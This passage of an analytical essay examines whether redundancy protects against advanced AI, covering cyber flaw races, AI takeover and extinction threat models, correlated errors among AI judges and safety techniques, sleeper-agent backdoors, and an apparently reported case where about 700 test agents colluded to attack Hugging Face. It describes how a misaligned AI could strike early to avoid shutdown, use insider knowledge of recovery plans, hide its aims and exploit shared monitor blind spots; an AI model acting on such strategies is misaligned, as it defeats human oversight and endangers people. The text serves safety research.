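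It seems to have helped that the flaws were hard to exploit, that the biggest hosts had the fix early, and that servers running PHP differ in their versions and settings. Whittaker concludes that "We got lucky", and many servers were still unpatched at the end of October. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the quiet outcome, because either good precautions or an exaggerated danger would explain it.

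The case does show that systems can share a flaw without all falling to the same attack. Suppose four backups share a flaw, and an attack that uses it works on any given configuration with probability 0.3. If all four have identical settings, the attack defeats them all with probability 0.3. If they have four different configurations, and the attack's success on each is independent, that probability drops to 0.3⁴, or under 1%. Accidental differences in configuration can therefore protect a monoculture, as long as the attacker's method is unreliable.

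An attacker that adapts its method to each configuration removes most of the protection that different backups provide. If its chance of defeating each one rises to 0.9, it defeats all four 66% of the time. Attackers may already be able to do this. According to SC Media UK, Dan Guido, chief executive of the security company Trail of Bits, said his company had an unpublished attack that worked on standard configurations.

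### A race to find the flaw first

The same tools help defenders. Hosting companies had a fix for the PHP flaws before attackers had a reliable exploit. But a fix doesn't protect anybody until owners install it.

Suppose a shared flaw exists, and attackers and defenders search for it with equal skill. Once the defenders find it, repairs take three months. The table shows the chance that attackers find the flaw before repairs are complete, assuming discoveries come at random.

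| Average time each side needs to find the flaw | Both start together | Defenders start six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 51% | 49% |
| 1 year | 61% | 39% |
| About 5 weeks | 96% | 4% |

Repair time hardly matters when both sides search for flaws slowly, but when both search fast, the outcome depends almost entirely on repair time and who has a head start. Better AI can therefore favour either side, depending on who gets it first and how quickly owners can patch.

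Defenders have some head start because the strongest models appear first at a few companies. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before any general release so that they could repair their software. Steffenson thinks this may give defenders time without changing the underlying contest. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the defenders' lead depends largely on how far such models trail the strongest ones. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. But a misaligned model inside a leading laboratory would not have to wait, so defenders could have no head start against it.

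Even a good head start leaves some flaws for the attacker. In the fast case, if there are 20 flaws and each has a 4% chance of reaching attackers in time, there is a more than 50% chance that at least one will.

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Writing such proofs has been very slow for people. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct took 20 person-years. AI could make this work much faster, because a computer can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it.

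Proofs weaken the case against monoculture. If everybody uses the same proven library, everybody gets the protection, and a different library without a proof may be the riskier choice. But a proof covers only a specific property under specific conditions. For example, it might guarantee that a program cannot crash with a memory error on one type of chip, for inputs up to a set size. That proof would not protect against a stolen password or a badly configured router.

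Acting quickly carries its own risk, because a hurried patch can itself stop a system. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, although CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half. Some Japanese banks also went offline during the PHP emergency, although Japanese officials knew of no successful attack there at the time.

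A patch that goes to every copy on the same day is a common cause in the beta-factor model. If it is faulty, every backup fails together. An owner can update a tenth of the machines first and watch them for a day, which limits the damage from a bad patch but gives attackers another day to attack the unpatched machines.

### Striking many targets at once

Human attackers need more people to strike more places, while copies of a model can work in parallel if they can coordinate, so their limits are computing power and money. At the median price in AISI's test, 1,000 runs would cost about $170,000, and half of them would finish within 16 hours. Attacking networks with alert staff would presumably cost more.

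Attacking in parallel also removes one of the defender's advantages. Suppose each break-in has a 1% chance that somebody notices and warns all the other owners. An attacker who breaks into 100 targets one at a time has a 37% chance of finishing before a warning goes out. If the attacker hits all 100 on the same night, any warning comes too late. The N-copy cost model includes the chance of discovery as a benefit to the defender, but that benefit depends on attacks coming one at a time.

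Simultaneous attacks also make repairs harder, as they do on power grids, because 100 companies may need the same specialists to restore their systems. Companies can then recover from stored copies only as fast as people, or other AI systems, can put those copies into service.

### Patience

A human gang has trouble waiting because its members need money, may quarrel and may talk to the police. Software can lie dormant for years using almost no resources, so an AI could wait for one of the half-hours after a power grid loses a component, when the grid has no safety margin.

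The evidence so far shows that AI models can persist at a task for days. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days without help. Nobody has published comparable evidence that a model can stick to a hidden plan for years.

An AI also has reasons to hurry that a person doesn't. Developers replace their models every few months, and a successor may not share the old model's aims. They can also retrain a model or switch it off at any time. A misaligned AI that expected this might attack early, even with a poor chance of success, because it would have no chance later. An AI that had escaped its developers' control would have more time. Frequent replacement works like the clean restarts of servers and has the same weakness, because replacing a model doesn't help if every new version acquires the same flaw in its aims.

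### Knowledge of the defender's plans

An outside attacker has to discover how a system works. The models in AISI's test did this within hours, starting without login details. A misaligned AI might not need to, because companies increasingly give AI systems the documents and access that an employee would have. An AI that helps write the recovery plan has information about where the backups are and which ones are untested. Sagan described this insider problem for nuclear guards, but a single AI model may be working in thousands of organisations.

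Companies are poorly prepared for a misaligned AI attacker. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Such an attacker most weakens defences that rely on secrecy, such as the defender's hidden choice of one copy to protect in the budget game.

However, defenders can rehearse against a copy of an AI attacker, which a government can't do with a human enemy. Developers can put a model through thousands of simulated situations and read records of what it did, as AISI did in its supply-chain test. This helps only to the extent that the model behaves the same way outside the simulation. Owners can also keep some things, such as the location of an offline backup, away from every AI system.

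### Physical reach

AI has changed physical attacks much less. No model can cut a cable bridge or blow up a transformer by itself. It would need a person it had paid or deceived, a robot, or equipment that will damage itself if sent certain digital commands. Digital access may not be enough. In the Polish attack of December 2025, wind turbines kept turning even though intruders had damaged control equipment at their sites.

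Physical spare parts therefore keep most of their value against an AI, especially where limits outside the digital system prevent a command from causing the worst damage. Each transformer still takes separate effort to destroy, and some of that effort is visible. This protection would weaken if robots became common enough that the AI could take over machines already at the site. One flaw in the robots' software would let it control many of them at once.

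An AI also needs the infrastructure it might attack. Its computers use electricity, and people repair the power stations and make the chips. A general blackout would stop the attacker too, unless it had secured data centres with their own power supply. Batteries and generators could keep it running for a while, but it would still need new chips as the old ones wore out.

### Frequent accidents and a rare catastrophe

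Much of the harm from AI may come from events far smaller than a takeover. Jackson, who works at the American research organisation RAND, expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect AI agents to complicated systems. Jackson draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable where parts interact in unforeseeable ways and there is little spare time or capacity to notice errors and respond. Jackson considers incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, all well short of national catastrophe, and concludes that countries that recover well could gain more from AI than countries that develop it first.

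Spare capacity clearly helps with such incidents, because it provides slack. It does not follow that the same preparations would stop an opponent.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished two approaches to security. Ordinary paranoia means imagining possible attacks and blocking each one. Someone with a security mindset instead tries to reduce the number of assumptions that must hold for the system to be safe. For example, a website's owner might protect a file of customers' passwords with a second firewall, in case the first one fails. Or the owner might store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are enough to check a login. The second design no longer assumes that the file stays secret, although an attacker who obtains it can still work out weak passwords.

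On this view, adding a backup is usually ordinary paranoia. It protects against a failure the designer thought of, but adds the assumption that the backup does not share the original's weakness. An AI that searches better than the designer can imagine will find the case where that assumption is false. Yudkowsky's advice is hard to follow, though, because nobody knows how to reduce the safety of a city or an advanced AI to a few assumptions that anyone can check. Until somebody does, a second layer with different weaknesses is useful because the argument for the first may be wrong.

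Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a catastrophe that begins with the gradual loss of spare capacity. In *What failure looks like* (2019), society hands more and more work to AI systems, some of which behave well only because it brings them influence. Eventually people can no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then sets off the first failures. These cause other systems to fail, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate.

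In this account, an AI does not have to defeat the backups, because the people who could have done the work by hand have retired or forgotten how. Christiano also doubts that smaller accidents would give enough warning, because people would remove the systems that misbehaved openly, and the ones that remained could include those best at hiding their aims. He argues from incentives and does not estimate how far automation would have to go. One precaution that follows from the argument, although Christiano does not propose it in the essay, is to keep enough people, tools and authority outside the automated systems to restart the essential ones.

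### Humanity's numbers and dispersion

Humanity has enormous redundancy. A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000. If each person independently had that chance of dying, the probability that nobody survived would be negligible. Extinction therefore requires a cause that reaches almost everyone, or an attacker that hunts down the survivors.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examined three such causes: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. It took into account that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The researchers did not think nuclear war was likely to kill everyone, but they could not rule out extinction through the other two. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that aim, gain control of important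 physical systems, deceive or persuade people into helping, and keep running without human maintenance afterwards.

These conditions make extinction much harder to cause than a severe disaster, but dispersion protects less against some threats than the number of people suggests. People in distant countries share a biology and an atmosphere. In the beta-factor model, these are common causes, and another billion people would not reduce them. Remote communities provide some separation, especially if they can feed themselves. The number of survivors is also a poor guide to what they could rebuild, because a modern economy depends on specialists and factories that exist in only a few places.

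### Whether better defences could stop a takeover

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could defend themselves against a misaligned AI rather than rely on luck. He was responding to a well-known scenario in which such an AI kills most of humanity around 2030. He objected that the scenario gives the attacker powerful new technology but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are. The same progress could bring cleaner indoor air, quicker detection of diseases, software with far fewer bugs, and personal AI assistants that warn their users about manipulation. Buterin still favoured slowing down AI development, and wanted many groups to hold defensive tools so that safety did not depend on one dominant power.

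One reply is that, in the scenario, governments and companies have already given the AI authority over their armies and industries, so it, or systems loyal to it, would be running the defences. Ten countries' defence systems amount to one if the same model controls them all. Buterin's case therefore depends on defenders having AI systems that do not share the attacker's aims, so the diversity and separation of those systems matter more than their number.

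Another reply is that physical defences are slow to build. A software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, but better ventilation in schools and offices takes years to install. An AI could strike before the work is done, or choose a weakness that nobody has covered. Supporters of Buterin's view can answer that even an incomplete defence makes failure more likely for an attacker that gets only one try. If clean air halves the number of infections and early detection halves it again, three quarters of the intended victims escape infection, and the survivors know that they are under attack.

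*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts protective measures by the stage at which they act. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the consequences. For fraudulent emails, avoidance could be law enforcement, defence could be spam filters, and remedy could be compensation. Layers at different stages tend to fail for different reasons, so they back each other up better than three spam filters do. But remedy requires institutions that still work and are still willing to help, so it helps least where a takeover has succeeded.

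### A service, a population or human control

Optimists and pessimists often disagree because they want redundancy to preserve different things.

| What has to survive | How it is lost | Do numbers and distance help? |
|---|---|---|
| A service, such as electricity | All its sources or routes fail together | Yes, unless they share a flaw |
| A population | A common cause kills everyone, or leaves too few to recover | A great deal, but less against causes that reach everywhere |
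| Human control over AI | AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back | Little, unless people can act independently of the AI |

The RAND study covers the second row. Its conclusion is only limited reassurance about the third, because billions of people could survive and still have no say over their future. An AI that wanted control would also have less need to kill everyone, so the difficulty of killing everyone would not protect people from it.

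Whether redundancy helps humans keep control of AI depends on whether a misaligned AI must defeat every organisation's precautions or only one's. Suppose five organisations run powerful AI systems, and an AI has a 10% chance of defeating the precautions at any one of them, independently. If any one organisation could shut down a rogue AI everywhere, the AI would have to defeat all five, and its chance would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if an AI that escapes from one organisation can copy itself beyond anybody's reach, it needs only one success, and its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Adding organisations lowers the first probability and raises the second. The dispersion that protects a population could therefore make escape easier, unless the organisations can also stop an AI that has escaped from one of the others.

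### Tests that could decide the matter

A modified version of AISI's range could answer part of the question. Researchers could build several networks that provide the same service, some identical and some different, and give the defenders AI as good as the attacker's. They would measure how often one network fell, how often all of them fell together, and how long the defenders took to restore service. If the different networks fell together about as often as the identical ones, diversity would add little protection against a capable AI. If joint failures stayed rare even when attackers had ten or a hundred times the budget, the optimists would have good evidence that the resources needed to attack every network still protect the service.

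To learn whether defenders repair flaws before attackers can exploit them, researchers would need the dates when defenders found each serious flaw in widely used software, when a reliable attack existed, and when most owners had installed the fix. The PHP case supplies some of these dates, but one case can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage.

Christiano's argument is a reason to run a different kind of exercise, in which a hospital, a port or a regional power company switches off its AI systems for a week, under safe conditions, to see what its staff can keep running. Repeating this every year would show whether the ability to recover was shrinking. The organizers would have to keep the plans away from the AI systems, since a misaligned one could otherwise prepare for the shutdown.

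No experiment can test extinction or a completed takeover. The closest thing we can measure is how much of the physical economy, from mining and power supply to chipmaking, can run without people. An AI that depends on millions of workers has to keep them alive and cooperative. Fully automating those industries would remove that constraint, no matter how many people there were or where they lived.

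## What changes if the backups are AI systems

AI developers use layers of protection against misaligned models. They train a model with several safety techniques and increasingly use other AI systems to check its work. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both cited defence in depth when describing their safety work. How well these layers protect people depends on how often they fail together.

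### Ten techniques and one shared cause

Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

In the beta-factor model, even a small proportion of shared failures removes most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and that a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten. The probability that all ten fail together is then about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is a hundred million times higher than if they failed independently and about the same as for two independent techniques.

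### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system's aims match what people intend, to see how much their failure modes overlap. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The table shows how many of the techniques they judged vulnerable to each of seven failure modes.

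| Failure mode | Vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Early in its development, the system starts pretending to share its developers' aims | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | 4 | 0 |
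| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| The technique costs so much that developers avoid it | 2 | 1 |

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, and a variant uses ratings from another AI system instead. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on answers from a weaker supervisor. All three have the first five weaknesses in the table, and the two that can use AI supervisors are also open to collusion. Like three identical pumps, the techniques can all fail for the same reasons, so a developer gains little extra protection by using all three.

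Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only weakness that Dung and Mai assign to both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system. But nobody has shown that debate works in the most capable general models. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

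The other two techniques have few weaknesses but are expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. Cost differs from the other failure modes because a technique can't serve as a backup if nobody pays for it.

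Dung and Mai based these judgements on published research and their own reasoning, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while their text says it may be prone to both. In terms of the joint-failure formula, they identify conditions x in which θ is high for several techniques at once, but they don't estimate how likely those conditions are or how often each technique would fail in them, so nobody can calculate a joint risk from the table.

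There is some experimental evidence of joint failure. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and others, who gave a model a hidden flaw that made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. The flaw could remain even after three standard kinds of safety training were used together.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers have much more data on AI models that check or vote with one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

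Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared company and design. They also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if employers ranked people independently and at random.

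Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement would be 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.46. Zero means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer.

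Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a problem for AI checkers because a checker is most likely to approve the mistakes it would make itself.

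### Nine judges and two votes

Larger panels have the same difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

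With that correlation, the number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges are added. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

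A group's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails at once. Suppose one of four equally likely conditions occurs, and models A, B and C fail as follows.

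| Condition | Group 1: which models fail | Group 2: which models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as if the models failed independently. A tester who examined only pairs therefore could not tell the groups apart, even though all three models fail together a quarter of the time in the first group and never in the second.

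Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. The paper tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. A calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The true figure is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a joint failure. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed.

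### What a second family of models adds

Choosing a checker from a different family, such as Llama or Qwen, does reduce the correlation, but the gain can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. They used 15 models and wrote the joint-failure formula with a correlation ρ in place of the covariance:

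P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell.

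An owner may get more protection from a more accurate checker than from one less closely related to the first model. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both accept the same false claim when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers that chance to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

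That advice is less safe against an attacker, who would look for questions that every model gets wrong. Against such an attacker, an accurate group with a shared weakness is worse than a less accurate group without one. All these figures also measure mistakes rather than aims, so two models that get the same legal question wrong won't necessarily help each other deceive people.

### Sources of likeness

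Copies of one model are the extreme case because they have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Copies can respond differently from one run to the next because a model picks its words partly at random, but an attack that tends to work on one tends to work on all. Models that descend from a common ancestor are nearly as alike. Kim and colleagues report that two of Meta's models, one of which added vision to a text model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

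*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, says that separately built models can share blind spots because developers use similar data, designs and training techniques. Goel and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to separate the causes of models' growing similarity and found that harder questions explained little of it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a different internal design may not be enough to reverse it. The fact that backups come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

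When AI backups make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation to the people supervising them. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on a new or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality.

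### About 700 agents in one attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test on tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage, more than 90% joined the attack.

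The agents had much in common. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared a motive to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they also showed a general inclination to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The separation between them failed because they all used the same internal software service.

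This case is strong evidence against assuming that a large number of copies will include enough that refuse. By the rule for Byzantine fault tolerance, a group of 1,200 can withstand at most 399 hostile members. However, the case did not test AI systems as backups, since nobody had asked these agents to check each other. The 1,200 were also the ones that had found the message board, which most of the tens of thousands never did.

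The investigation itself relied on AI checkers, because the records were so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR saw no evidence that either copy was lying, but could not rule out deliberate deception elsewhere in the analysis.

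### Teams that check less than one agent

AI systems can also fail as backups without intending harm. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a budget that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

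The teams' programs usually missed more cases than those of single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The gap did not simply grow with model ability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

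Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles the social shirking that Sagan described among guards. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. The researchers counted a team as having tested the program if any of its nine agents did, so nine independent agents should have tested more often than one, but the teams tested less often.

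The next table covers the sepsis task. Its last column gives the share of each gain that came from doing more to test for, find and fix harm.

| Change from the basic team | Gain in cases caught, in points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 13, which could be chance | 74% |
| Name one agent as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 | 6% |
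| Name a lead and write the document | 32 | 62% |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming a lead and writing a safety document was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks. In the news task, the link between checking and safety was weaker and appeared consistently with only one model. The study covers only Claude models. Another Claude model that knew each run's outcome classified the agents' behaviour.

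These teams had no attacker. A safety lead with the power to change any part of the system is a good remedy for shirking, but an attacker who captured the lead would gain that power too. An owner who expects an attack could let the lead stop or correct the work but require a separate check before a change takes effect.

### Whether different systems would collude

Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people could use many powerful AI systems safely without trusting any one of them, because developers can make it difficult for the systems to collude. Developers can train the systems differently, give them separate tasks, limit what they know about each other, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work. To collude, the systems would then have to identify each other, agree on a plan and trust everyone involved to stay silent.

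Having more systems does help if they make their choices independently. If each of ten such systems has a 90% chance of staying silent about a plot, the chance that all ten stay silent is only 35%. With copies of one model, that chance could be close to 90%, because whatever persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest.

The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without being told to, but it took place under nearly the opposite of Drexler's conditions. Most of the agents were copies, they could talk freely, and they had a common goal. The attack is therefore a good argument against relying on many copies, but only a weak one against relying on varied systems. Measurements of similar mistakes across AI systems are a more serious objection, because they suggest that varied systems are hard to obtain.

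Drexler's approach works without an honest majority if one system reports the plot and people can check the report. Kohli's results allow a rough comparison with voting. The majority vote of nine judges was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. If a person had settled every item on which the judges disagreed, only 29 wrong answers would have gone through, but the person would have had to check 681 items. The approach therefore works best where objections are rare or where checking one is much easier than doing the original work. It fails if people can't understand the objection, and a compromised system could hide a true warning among false ones.

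### Voting among AI systems

DeVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a stricter arrangement. Several AI systems receive the same input, and the combined system acts only when enough of them agree. The usual rule requires four systems to withstand one that is faulty or malicious. The systems run isolated from each other and differ in design, training data, hardware and, ideally, supplier. DeVadoss and Artzt cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers that could outvote a faulty one and a fifth, independent computer as a backup.

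AI systems make the voting harder because two honest language models may answer the same question in different words, or recommend different but equally sensible actions. DeVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the answers to a short list of possible actions. This is practical for a car that must brake or continue, but less so for a long report or a computer program.

Systems can also agree on a wrong answer. In one of the proposal's examples, four of a car's five systems classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and keeps driving. That is the right outcome if the object is a bag, but if it is a person and the four systems share a blind spot, the vote overrules the only system that classified it correctly. Letting any one system stop the car would prevent this, but it would also cause more unnecessary stops.

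The next table compares three arrangements of ten AI systems. Each system has a 10% chance of being compromised. The last column adds a 1% chance that a single cause compromises all ten.

| Arrangement | Compromised systems needed for failure | Independent | Identical copies | Independent, plus a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can raise an alarm that people can check | 10 | One in ten billion | 10% | 1% |
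| Vote with Byzantine fault tolerance | 4 | 1.3% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Any one can cause the harm alone | 1 | 65% | 10% | 65% |

The vote works only if at most three of the ten systems are compromised. This is usually true of independent systems, but not of copies whenever any one of them fails. DeVadoss and Artzt recognise this and call for varied systems, but they present a design and report no experiment showing that available models are varied enough. The last row shows that isolation matters too, because adding different systems makes the whole more dangerous if every system can reach the outside world without waiting for the vote.

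### Measuring joint failure under attack

To establish how many protections a group of AI systems provides against an adversary, researchers would have to attack the group, because a test on ordinary questions can't show this. They would take checkers from several developers, give a capable AI attacker a large budget, and count how often it gets a harmful action past one checker, more than a third of them, and all of them. For comparison, they would run the same attacks on an equal number of copies of the best checker.

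One number could summarise the result. If the average checker misses an attack with probability p, and all of them miss it with probability q, the group is worth n independent checkers, where

pⁿ = q, so n = log q / log p

Ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 and all fail together with probability 0.01 protect as well as two independent ones, so n is 2. Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and all nine were wrong together 5.1% of the time, which makes n about 2.6. If n stayed near 1 under attack, the different systems would amount to a single protection, but an n close to the number of checkers would make a strong case for varied AI backups. For a group that votes, what matters is how often the attacker gets past more than a third of its members.

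Confirming that checkers rarely fail together takes many trials. To be 95% confident that all of them fail together less than once in 1,000 attacks, researchers need to run about 3,000 varied attacks without a joint failure. As with life-critical software, no test can justify a failure rate as low as the one in ten billion that ten techniques would have if they failed independently.

Measuring willingness to collude would require a separate experiment. Researchers could put agents in a simulated workplace where one of them breaks a rule to the others' benefit, and record how often nobody reports it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, shared a motive and could communicate. The experiment could change one of these factors at a time to test whether different models still join in when they can communicate, and whether copies of the same model still act together when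 they can't.

To test safety techniques, developers could plant the same hidden flaw in many copies of a model, apply the techniques separately and in combination, and count how often the flaw survives. That would replace some of Dung and Mai's yes-or-no judgements with rates. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to remove than one that develops in ordinary training, so developers would need to repeat the test with several kinds of flaws.
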